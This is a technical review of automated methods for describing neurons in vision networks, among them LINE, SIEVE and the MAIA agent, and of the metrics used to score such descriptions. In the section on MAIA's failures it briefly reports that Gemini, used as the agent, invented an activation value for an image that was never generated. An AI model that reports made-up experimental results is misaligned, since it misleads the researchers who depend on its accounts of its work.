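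The Describe-and-Dissect paper left CLIP-Dissect out of this test because its word list could contain the right answer. That objection is fair when the list consists of the class names. But CLIP-Dissect had earlier scored 0.53 with a list of 20,000 common English words, apparently on the same measure, since MILAN scored 0.28 in both tests. So for neurons that stand for a single kind of object, picking a common word seems to work at least as well as writing a phrase.

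One of DnD's ablations also suggests this. When CLIP picked a single word from the same list for each image, instead of using BLIP's caption, the MPNet similarity fell only from 0.459 to 0.447. Bai and colleagues believe full captions help more in the middle layers, where single words gave the language model too little information. They give examples of this but no measurement.

For neurons in the middle layers, Bai and colleagues used MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset of human-written descriptions on which MILAN was trained. They selected 103 ResNet-152 neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar, and measured how closely each method's descriptions matched the human ones. They also tried giving every neuron the same label, "depictions".

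| Description | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| DnD | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| Human sentences compared with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

On average, the word "depictions" scored higher than every method on every measure, although it contains no information about any neuron. DnD scored slightly higher than it only in the last of the four blocks, on CLIP similarity and BERTScore. "Depictions" probably scored well because MILAN's workers disagreed so much. A vague word that is moderately close to all three of their sentences scores higher than a specific phrase that matches only one. The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure, with DnD first of the three on CLIP similarity and last on MPNet similarity.

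Bai and colleagues conclude that MILANNOTATIONS should not serve as a standard for comparing methods. Their result also casts doubt on the measures, because a meaningless label can reach an average CLIP similarity of 0.79. DnD's 0.76 on the last layer is therefore hard to interpret without a similar baseline. The gap between two methods on the same neurons is more informative than either score.

Another test in the Describe-and-Dissect paper scores descriptions using neuron activations instead of comparing texts. It takes the name of a class that ResNet-50 was not trained to recognise, finds the neuron whose description is closest to that name, and measures how well the neuron's activation separates pictures of the class from other pictures. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a random picture of the class activates the neuron more than a random other picture, so guessing gives 0.5.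 Neurons chosen using DnD's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.74 on CIFAR-100 and 0.71 on Places365, compared with 0.59, 0.65 and 0.65 for neurons chosen using MILAN's.

This is better evidence than the ratings, because a description does well only if the neuron responds more to new pictures of the thing described. It supports DnD over MILAN, but Bai and colleagues did not include CLIP-Dissect in the test. When *Beyond Top Activations* repeated the test with both DnD and CLIP-Dissect, CLIP-Dissect did better on all three datasets, scoring 0.76 against 0.70 on CIFAR-10, 0.73 against 0.72 on CIFAR-100 and 0.73 against 0.69 on Places365.

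### Descriptions of a satellite-image network

Bai and colleagues also used DnD on networks that process satellite images. One was a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images in ten classes such as forest, pasture and river. They probed it with EuroSAT, ImageNet and Broden together and looked for words that came up often in the descriptions of neurons in its fourth block. For each word, they deleted the neurons whose descriptions contained it.

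The most common word, "fishing", appeared in the descriptions of 41.65 per cent of the neurons. Deleting all these neurons did not change the accuracy, which stayed at 95.26 per cent overall and was the same as before in each of the ten classes. Another 29.74 per cent of the neurons had descriptions containing "pink" or "purple", and deleting those reduced the accuracy to 24.33 per cent. Accuracy fell to zero in six classes, including forest, pasture, and sea or lake, but only from 95 to 88.33 per cent for annual crops.

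A reader with only the descriptions would probably have guessed that neither group mattered much, since the task has no obvious connection with fishing or with pink. That guess would have been badly wrong for the second group. Yet "pink" and "purple" may correctly describe the images that most activate those neurons. Two thirds of the probing dataset's sources are collections of everyday photographs, and a description of what those photographs have in common need not explain how the network distinguishes a forest from a pasture. Zaigrajew and colleagues name satellite imagery as a field that may lack good text and image generators, which would make it even harder to get accurate descriptions from a pretrained tool.

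Deleting two fifths of a layer would normally change at least a few predictions, so the "Fishing" neurons were probably either inactive on satellite images or active but with output that the rest of the network didn't use. If they were inactive, the description may be true of photographs but irrelevant to the images the network was built to classify.

Bai and colleagues interpret "pink" and "purple" as spurious correlations, meaning features that occur with certain classes in the training images but don't define them. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the neurons could equally be responding to something useful in satellite images that DnD failed to name. Bai and colleagues also didn't compare the result with deleting the same number of random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from losing these particular neurons and how much from losing nearly 30 per cent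 of the block.

They did compare against deleting random neurons for a second network, Tile2Vec, which turns aerial photographs of farmland into embeddings. A separate classifier then uses the embeddings to predict the land cover, with an accuracy of 71.63 per cent. They deleted neurons whose descriptions were unlike those of any other neuron in the layer, treating them as uninterpretable. After they retrained the classifier, accuracy stayed between 71.07 and 72.04 per cent, depending on the layer, even with more than half of a layer deleted. Deleting random neurons lowered it to between 68.96 and 70.99 per cent.

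From this they infer that many of the deleted neurons contributed little, but retraining lets the classifier compensate for the missing neurons. When they kept the original classifier, deleting 23 per cent of the first layer's neurons based on their descriptions cut accuracy to 51 per cent, so the network had been relying on those neurons. Random deletion was worse by 2.5 to 6.5 points across the five layers. The descriptions therefore carry some information about which neurons the network can spare, but a neuron with an odd description is not necessarily useless.

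## LINE, SIEVE and MAIA: testing and revising a description

Describe-and-Dissect tests five candidates on generated images and keeps the best, but it doesn't use the results to write new ones, so if all five are wrong, its final description is wrong too. Three other training-free methods make more use of such tests. LINE gives the test scores to a language model, which proposes a new description to test. SIEVE discards labels whose generated images fail to activate the neuron. In MAIA, a model that handles both text and images plans its own experiments and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

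### How LINE searches for a description

Zaigrajew and colleagues released LINE in April 2026. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts, each listed with the neuron's mean activation on images of that concept. To start, LINE runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and ranks the class names by the neuron's mean activation. It puts the top five names on the scoreboard, along with five random ones to broaden the search. LINE then rescores all ten on generated images so that their scores can be compared fairly with those of later concepts.

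Each round has four steps:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes one new concept of one to three words.
2. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of the concept, varying the camera angle and lighting.
3. LINE runs the images through the network and records the neuron's activations.
4. The mean of the five activations becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.

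In symbols, if $A_t$ is the set of activations for concept $t$, the score is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t} a$$

After ten rounds, LINE gives the language model the three highest-scoring concepts and has it generate one that summarizes what they share. LINE tests this summary like any other concept, then uses whichever concept scores highest as the neuron's description.

LINE's language model receives only words and numbers, not images or captions. One worked example in its prompt lists high scores for "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian", and gives "polka dots" as the answer. LINE can propose spots from such a list and then test the proposal on the neuron, whereas Describe-and-Dissect would find them only if BLIP's captions mentioned them.

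Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the mean activation because AUC, the more usual measure, is often so close to its maximum of 1 that the language model can't use it to choose between two good concepts. However, the mean favors concepts that activate the neuron most strongly, with no penalty for leaving out other things it responds to. If a neuron responds very strongly to bicycle wheels and a little less to cartwheels, "bicycle wheel" will score higher than "wheel", although "wheel" describes the neuron's selectivity better.

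The search is also slow. LINE took nearly seven minutes per neuron on a ResNet-50, so a layer of 2,048 neurons would take almost ten days on one graphics processor. Image generation accounts for 88 per cent of the computing time.

### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

Zaigrajew and colleagues give a full record of the search for a description of neuron 1255 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The starting scoreboard had "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35. The other six concepts, including "beer glass" and "chocolate sauce", scored 0.27 or less.

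| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" scored two thirds higher than "pool table" and became the label. The language model had proposed it on the mistaken grounds that pool tables, like dumbbells and barbells, involve the use of weights. The proposal still succeeded because the method selects concepts by how strongly they activate the neuron. Testing therefore makes a small language model useful even if most of its proposals are wrong.

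Three of the ten rounds were wasted on concepts already on the scoreboard. The prompt forbids the language model to repeat its own earlier proposals, but apparently allows it to repeat the starting names. The low score for "weighted axis" is also hard to interpret, because it is unclear what a photograph of a weighted axis would show. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that for abstract concepts like this, the instructions about angle and lighting often affected the picture more than the concept did.

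The final label doesn't explain the pool tables. The network classifies scenes, so the neuron might respond to something that gyms and games rooms share, or to each of them separately. LINE didn't test "gym" or "games room". Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search keeps to the highest-scoring direction and can miss other concepts a neuron responds to. They think "table-based exercise" captures the broader theme, but its images activated the neuron less than half as much as those for "weightlifting", and less than pool tables did.

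### How LINE compares with earlier methods

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE against CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) and INVERT, which uses annotated images to pick the concept whose pictures the neuron's activation best separates from other pictures. They used 100 neurons from each of six networks, including two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. In each cell of this table, the first number is the AUC from the CoSy benchmark, which compares generated images of the description with ordinary photographs. The second is the correlation, over a whole dataset of photographs, between the neuron's activation and the description's fit to each photograph, as scored by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

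| Network | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
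| ViT-B/16 | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |
| Overall | 0.95 / 0.047 | 0.84 / 0.024 | 0.82 / 0.024 | 0.76 / 0.041 |

The paper prints the correlations multiplied by ten. An entry of 1.11 in its appendix confirms this, because no correlation can exceed 1. The overall correlation for INVERT appears to be an error, since it doesn't match the average of its six rows, 0.030.

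LINE has the highest AUC for every network. It also has the highest correlation for four of them, but DnD beats it on both Places365 networks. Every correlation in the table is below 0.1, and a correlation that low means a description accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation. SigLIP's errors must be part of the reason, and most photographs in a large dataset are unrelated to any given label. Even so, descriptions that look excellent on generated images predict very little of how these neurons respond to ordinary photographs.

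DnD ranks last on AUC partly because of a bug that Zaigrajew and colleagues found in how its code crops images for transformers, which affects its scores on ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. On the four ResNets alone, DnD averages 0.83, about the same as INVERT's 0.84, while CLIP-Dissect averages 0.89 and LINE 0.95. These ResNet scores support the researchers' expectation that fixing the bug wouldn't close the gap with LINE.

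About half of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect comes from a step simpler than the loop, choosing among class names by measuring the neuron's activation instead of using CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues also scored a version of LINE that stops at the starting scoreboard and returns the best class name. Its overall AUC was 0.90, which is 0.06 higher than CLIP-Dissect's. The loop and the summary step add another 0.05.

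The language model's proposals supplied the winning label for 25 per cent of neurons on average and up to 44 per cent in some cases. They matter more when the starting list is poor. With only a tenth of the class names available, they supplied the winning label for up to 58 per cent of neurons, and AUC fell by no more than 0.06. That small drop overstates the search's robustness, because the mean activation difference, which measures how much more the label's images activate the neuron than ordinary photographs do, fell by between a fifth and a third. Running 20 rounds instead of 10 helped, with steady gains up to about round 15.

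The loop raised the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six networks, including both transformers, the best class name correlated better with the neuron's activation than LINE's final label did. One would expect this from a search that maximises mean activation, since it finds concepts that activate the neuron more strongly but don't describe the rest of its behaviour any better.

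### SIEVE and the effect of discarding labels

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (March 2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues present SIEVE, a method that uses test results to reject labels instead of improving them. They argue that earlier methods describe every neuron as if it had a clear function, when some are redundant or respond to nothing in particular. SIEVE concentrates on a network's second-to-last layer.

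SIEVE first drops neurons that lack a distinct response, keeping a neuron only if its 99th-percentile activation over the probing dataset is more than 10 times its median. For each remaining neuron, it takes the top 20 images, crops each to the most active region and groups similar crops into clusters. It then uses CLIP to compare each cluster with a word list, as in CLIP-Dissect. The two words with the highest average similarity to a cluster become hypotheses, so one neuron can receive several labels.

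To verify a label, SIEVE generates images of it and calculates the activation rate, the share of images that activate the neuron more than 99 per cent of the probing dataset does. If $G$ is the set of generated images, $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ for image $x$, and $T_k$ is the threshold for the neuron's top 1 per cent, then

$$\mathrm{AR}_k = \frac{1}{|G|}\,\big|\{x \in G : a_k(x) > T_k\}\big|$$

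One neuron in a ResNet-18 had two candidate labels drawn from its top images. The activation rate was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat", so SIEVE rejected the beard label.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's mean activation rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 for CLIP-Dissect and 51.5 for DnD. Much of this difference comes from how Ji and colleagues calculate the mean. They average the activation rates of all hypotheses, discard every hypothesis below that average, and then average the rest.

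Suppose five labels have activation rates of 95, 90, 70, 40 and 25 per cent. Their mean is 64 per cent. Discarding the two labels below the mean raises it to 85 per cent without changing any label. The same rule would raise the score of CLIP-Dissect or any other method whose labels vary in quality, and Ji and colleagues don't say that they applied it to the other methods.

Their ablation study gives an idea of the size of the effect:

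| Version of SIEVE | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 86.3% |
| Without clustering | 81.5% |
| Without dropping neurons | 77.9% |
| Without verifying labels | 72.9% |
| Without any of the three | 45.6% |

Verification accounts for about 13 of the 28 points by which SIEVE beats CLIP-Dissect, and dropping neurons accounts for about 8. If these effects are additive, which they may not be, only about 7 points are left for better labels. The fair comparison would start with the same neurons and discard the same share of them before scoring CLIP-Dissect's labels.

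A test on last-layer neurons, where the correct label is the class name, also suggests that SIEVE's labels are not much better than CLIP-Dissect's. When both methods used a list of 3,000 common words, the MPNet similarity between label and class name was 0.455 for SIEVE and 0.446 for CLIP-Dissect. When both used Broden's vocabulary, CLIP-Dissect was ahead by about the same margin.

The filters still give users more reason to trust a label from SIEVE than one from CLIP-Dissect, which always returns a word. But they leave some neurons with fewer labels or none, and Ji and colleagues do not report how many. The mean activation rate of 86 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how much of the layer it covers.

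SIEVE was also tested on a ResNet-18 trained on EuroSAT satellite images, where its activation rate was 75.5 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. The generated images did not look much like aerial photographs, so a label can pass this test and still be irrelevant to satellite images, as with DnD's "fishing" neurons.

### The dispute over cropping

SIEVE crops its images to remove irrelevant background, as FALCON and DnD do. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping for vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". They point out that FALCON and DnD, the two methods on CoSy that depend on crops, both score poorly. In early layers, where a neuron's feature is often small and cropping should help most, LINE kept its average AUC above 0.8 without cropping, and DnD did consistently worse.

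This evidence is weak because it comes from comparing whole methods that differ in many ways. LINE chooses its label by measuring activations over many rounds, while DnD relies on captions and a single test. DnD also adds its crops to the whole images instead of replacing them, and a bug in the cropping code affected its transformer scores. SIEVE crops and reports high activation rates, but these depend so heavily on filtering that they are inconclusive too.

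A direct test would run one method with and without cropping and change nothing else. Ji and colleagues tested SIEVE without each of its three main parts, but cropping was not one of them. The best guess for now is that cropping helps with neurons whose feature is recognisable on its own, like a bow tie, and hurts when the reader needs the surroundings to identify the fragment.

### MAIA: an agent that designs experiments

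LINE and SIEVE run the same kind of test every time. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent designed to work more like a researcher. MAIA is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, with instructions and a set of tools. It writes short Python programs that call the tools, then uses the results to choose its next step.

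One of MAIA's tools fetches the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. Another generates images from a prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a third edits an image according to a written instruction. MAIA can run any of these images through the network to get the neuron's activation and a copy of the image with the active region highlighted. Highlighting keeps some of the benefit of cropping while still showing where the region is in the image. MAIA can also prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the hypotheses so far, to describe a set of images.

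MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The neuron's top images showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible explanations, then generated and edited images to test each one. The neuron's activation rose when MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face.

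The top images alone could not have shown whether the neuron responds to chins or neckties, because the two appeared together. The edit changes one and, if it works properly, leaves the other alone. The same kind of experiment could distinguish "wheels" from "spokes" for the imagined neuron in the first section. MAIA could generate an image of a bicycle, replace its spoked wheels with solid discs, and check whether the activation falls.

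Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons to test MAIA on cases where the correct description was known. Each neuron is an object detector whose activation is its confidence that an image contains a concept specified in text. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two, such as trains or instruments, or to one only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true concept and two descriptions and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73 per cent of the time. For the quarter of these neurons that human experts had also described using the same tools as MAIA, the judges preferred MAIA's description to the experts' 53 per cent of the time.

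These judges compared descriptions with the truth rather than with top images, so the result is more reliable than most ratings of neuron descriptions. But it shows only which description is closer, not how often MAIA is right, and MILAN is a weak baseline. The synthetic neurons are also limited to what an object detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention that some real neurons respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle tyres, which their detector can't reproduce.

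The MAIA paper tested labels for 300 real neurons from three networks. GPT-4 wrote prompts for images that should activate each neuron according to its label, and for unrelated images, and DALL-E 3 generated the pictures. MAIA's labels did better than MILAN's on all three networks. The revised version of the paper, from 2025, adds CLIP-Dissect, which comes close to MAIA. On ResNet-152, the mean activation for matching images was 3.50 with MAIA's labels and 3.37 with CLIP-Dissect's. On CLIP's own image encoder, the figures were 3.41 and 3.36.

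On ResNet-152 and the CLIP encoder, unrelated images activated the neurons less with CLIP-Dissect's labels than with MAIA's. CLIP-Dissect therefore separated matching images from unrelated ones slightly better, by 2.23 to 2.17 on ResNet-152 and by 1.81 to 1.66 on the CLIP encoder. MAIA was clearly better only on DINO, a vision transformer, where matching images scored 1.93 with its labels and 0.44 with CLIP-Dissect's, and most of that difference came from a single layer. For many neurons, then, a word list and one pass through CLIP do about as well as an agent that runs a series of experiments.

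In another test, online workers read a description and chose which of four sets of ImageNet photographs strongly activated the neuron, so guessing would give 25 per cent. They were right 78.5 per cent of the time with MAIA's descriptions of ResNet-152 neurons, 66.0 with MILAN's and 85.5 with the experts'. For DINO neurons, the figures were 67.4, 48.0 and 81.2. The test used no generated images, so it is good evidence that MAIA's descriptions are informative about the neurons, and that the experts' are more so.

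The clearest case for experiments comes from a task where the top images are misleading. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against its own kind of background. Its accuracy was 73.1 per cent on test images where the backgrounds were different. They had MAIA examine the 50 most informative neurons and keep those that responded to a breed whatever the background. A new classifier that used only the 22 neurons MAIA kept reached 83.7 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-4V caption the same neurons' top images without running experiments. When they kept the neurons whose captions were about dogs and not backgrounds, accuracy was 69.0 per cent.

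GPT-4V was much more useful with experiments than without them, as one would expect if testing helps to distinguish a dog from the grass behind it. The comparison is not exact, because MAIA selected neurons itself, while people selected them from the captions. The conditions also favoured MAIA. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the dog pictures and version 1.5 generated MAIA's test images, so the two sets probably looked much alike.

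### What goes wrong with MAIA

MAIA's tools often fail. The image editor sometimes leaves the object in place, removes the wrong one or changes too much of the picture. It handles removal instructions especially badly, so MAIA's prompt instructs it to request replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, results improved on two of the three networks. DALL-E 3 also generated the images for the evaluation, which may explain part of the gain.

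MAIA also shows confirmation bias. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any of the top photographs had, then stopped experimenting and gave a description that fitted little besides that scene. The instructions may encourage this, because they tell MAIA to update its hypotheses only when activations exceed those of earlier experiments. Like LINE's scoring rule, this favours extreme examples over the neuron's ordinary behaviour. It also makes MAIA less likely to revise a hypothesis when an image that should have activated the neuron doesn't, which is often the most useful result of an experiment.

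LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse than GPT-4V in the same role. Both tended to describe the images instead of revising their hypotheses, and both sometimes made up results. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat image that had never been generated. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

Later projects have kept MAIA's design and changed the model. *OpenMAIA* (2025), by Lopez Camuñas, Li and colleagues, runs MAIA on open-source models. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives local models a shortened version of MAIA's instructions, asks for small experiments of one to three prompts, and makes the agent conclude after 25 rounds. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools for an agent that can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can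 build on variables from its earlier experiments.

Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that such agents are complex and hard to interpret, and that a simple loop with a small language model is enough. They don't compare LINE with MAIA, so their results can't show whether LINE's fixed procedure finds better descriptions than an agent does. LINE's record is easier to check, because it lists every concept with its score and images. But LINE only measures how strongly each concept activates the neuron. It can't change one thing in an image while keeping the rest the same.

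### Erasing the object from a photograph

Zaigrajew and colleagues checked LINE's finished labels by editing images. They took photographs from Places365 that strongly activated a neuron in a ResNet-50 and prompted an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove whatever the label named. They compared the neuron's activation before and after the edit.

For a neuron labelled "volcano", erasing the volcano brought the activation close to zero. Erasing the steam train did the same for a "steam train" neuron, and removing or altering a barometer lowered the activation of a "barometer" neuron. A generated image can show that a concept is enough to activate a neuron, but it may contain other things that usually accompany the concept. Erasing the object from a real photograph tests whether the activation in that photograph depends on the object, or whether the sky and landscape are enough to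 produce it.

The test often failed for reasons unrelated to the label. The editor sometimes left the object in the picture or changed something else. For one neuron, five of the six edits lowered the activation and the sixth raised it. Some edited images also had a different resolution, and Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that this could lower the activation by itself. They conclude that a person still has to inspect the edits, and give examples instead of an overall success rate.

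Zaigrajew and colleagues describe no control for the effects of editing itself, such as having the editor remove another object of similar size or return the photograph with nothing removed. Small decreases in activation are therefore hard to interpret. The falls to near zero are more convincing, since a change of resolution is unlikely to silence a neuron completely.

Even a perfect image editor would leave some labels undecided. Erasing a steam train may also erase its smoke. Erasing a bicycle's wheels also removes the spokes, so the activation would fall whether the neuron responded to wheels or to spokes. To tell which, the editor would have to remove the spokes and leave the rest of the wheel.

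## How descriptions are scored, and which scores can be trusted

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) beats CLIP-Dissect when people rate descriptions against a neuron's top-activating images, but it does worse on average when people judge images from the whole range of activations. Which method looks best therefore depends on the score, and most studies don't explain their choice of score. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures by writing them all in the same form.

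### Comparing two lists of numbers

For a probing dataset of $N$ images, the vector $a$ holds the neuron's activation on each image, and the vector $c$ holds the probability that each image shows the described concept. The values in $c$ can come from human raters, existing labels or a model such as SigLIP. A researcher can also generate images and assume that each one shows what its prompt described. Nearly every published evaluation compares $a$ with $c$, and a description is good if $c$ predicts $a$.

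Some measures need yes-or-no values. For these, the neuron counts as active on a fixed share of images, such as the 5 per cent with the highest activations, and the concept counts as present if its probability is at least one half. Let $A$ be the set of images that activate the neuron and $C$ the set that show the concept. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

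Recall is the share of activating images that the description covers. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the neuron as a detector for the concept. Network Dissection measures intersection over union (IoU) on pixels.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with an imaginary neuron that responds only to pets. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The first three activate the neuron.

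| Description | Pictures it fits | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | all six | 3 of 6, or 0.5 | 3 of 3, or 1 | 0.5 |
| pet | both dogs and the cat | 3 of 3, or 1 | 3 of 3, or 1 | 1 |
| dog | both dogs | 2 of 2, or 1 | 2 of 3, or 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | only the cat | 1 of 1, or 1 | 1 of 3, or 0.33 | 0.33 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would do the same, since it equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$ and so always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

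Other measures use the activations themselves. AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,(N-|C|)} \sum_{i \in C} \sum_{j \notin C} \Big( \mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j] \Big)$$

Mean activation difference (MAD) subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

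$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N-|C|}\sum_{i \notin C} a_i$$

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two vectors rise and fall together:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each vector. A correlation of 1 means the activation follows the concept exactly, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

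### Two sanity checks

The pets example suggests a general test for a measure. If a description is right, a narrower or broader one should score lower. Oikarinen and colleagues imitate a description that is too narrow by deleting a random half of the concept's labels, and one that is too broad by adding false labels to random images until the number of labels doubles. A measure passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90 per cent of neurons in both checks. They ran the checks on neurons from vision and language models, and on ideal neurons whose activation matches a concept perfectly.

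Five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for counting the concept as present is lowered. Precision, AUC and MAD failed when half the labels were missing. Recall and a version of AUC with the roles of neuron and concept swapped failed when there were false labels. Accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, failed both checks. WPMI, a relative of the rule CLIP-Dissect uses to choose words, passed or failed depending on its settings.

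Most of the failures happen because a typical neuron is active on few images and a typical concept appears in few. This table applies the definitions to an ideal neuron whose activation is 1 on 10 of 10,000 images and 0 on the rest.

| Measure | Correct labels | Half of them deleted | As many false ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
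| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Deleting half the labels moves five images that activate the neuron into the group "without the concept", alongside 9,990 images that don't activate it. Five images are too few to noticeably change that group's average activation or ranking, so AUC and MAD hardly move, although the description now misses half of what the neuron responds to. If the neuron were active on half of all images, the same deletion would lower AUC to 0.83. Accuracy hardly changes whether labels are deleted or added, because thousands of images with neither the concept nor any activation outweigh the rest.

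Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on a vision transformer using real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. This addresses the possible objection that nobody would describe a neuron with a random half of the pictures of dogs. They replaced a class with the next broader category, or a broad category with its largest subclass. The five measures passed again.

A measure can pass and still be unreliable, and cosine similarity is an example. Adding 1 to all of a neuron's activations doesn't change which images it responds to, and a later layer could easily cancel the change. But in a test on neurons that represent known bird features, adding 1 lowered cosine similarity's success at finding the right descriptions from about 0.9 to below 0.05, while the other measures' results did not change. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the mean first.

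### Which measures find the right description

That test is part of a second comparison, which uses neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron against every description on a list that included the correct one. They measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

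| Measure | Average success |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.804 |
| AUC | 0.757 |
| MAD | 0.695 |
| Recall | 0.672 |

Correlation also ranked first or close to it in nearly every setting, with an average rank of 1.6. Measures that use the full range of activations tend to do a little better than those that reduce each activation to yes or no, probably because no single threshold suits all neurons.

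Precision does almost as well as F1 here, even though it failed one of the checks, perhaps because most wrong descriptions on these lists name something else altogether rather than a narrower version of the right one. The comparison is also weak evidence about hidden neurons, which nobody trained to match a class. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues put more weight on the sanity checks. They seem right to, since the problem with rare concepts follows from the formulas and would arise in any network.

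### Ratings of top-activating images

Ratings of a neuron's top-activating images measure only recall, since the score is in effect the share of those images that show the concept.

For the imagined wheel neuron, "wheels" fits 14 of the top 15 images, so its recall is 0.93. "Man-made objects" fits all 15 and scores 1. Real raters would probably prefer "wheels", because they are usually asked how well a description suits the images as a group, and a vague phrase is unsatisfying. But this preference reflects their taste in descriptions, since they can't tell whether other man-made objects activate the neuron.

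Recall is popular because it is cheap. It needs labels for only ten or fifteen images, whereas correlation needs a label for every image in the dataset. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen et al.) estimates that labelling the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for one neuron and one description costs about $600, with three workers per image.

They reduced this to 72 cents in two steps. They mostly sample the images likely to affect the correlation most, such as those where both the activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept are far from average. They then weight each sampled image to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. This matches the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

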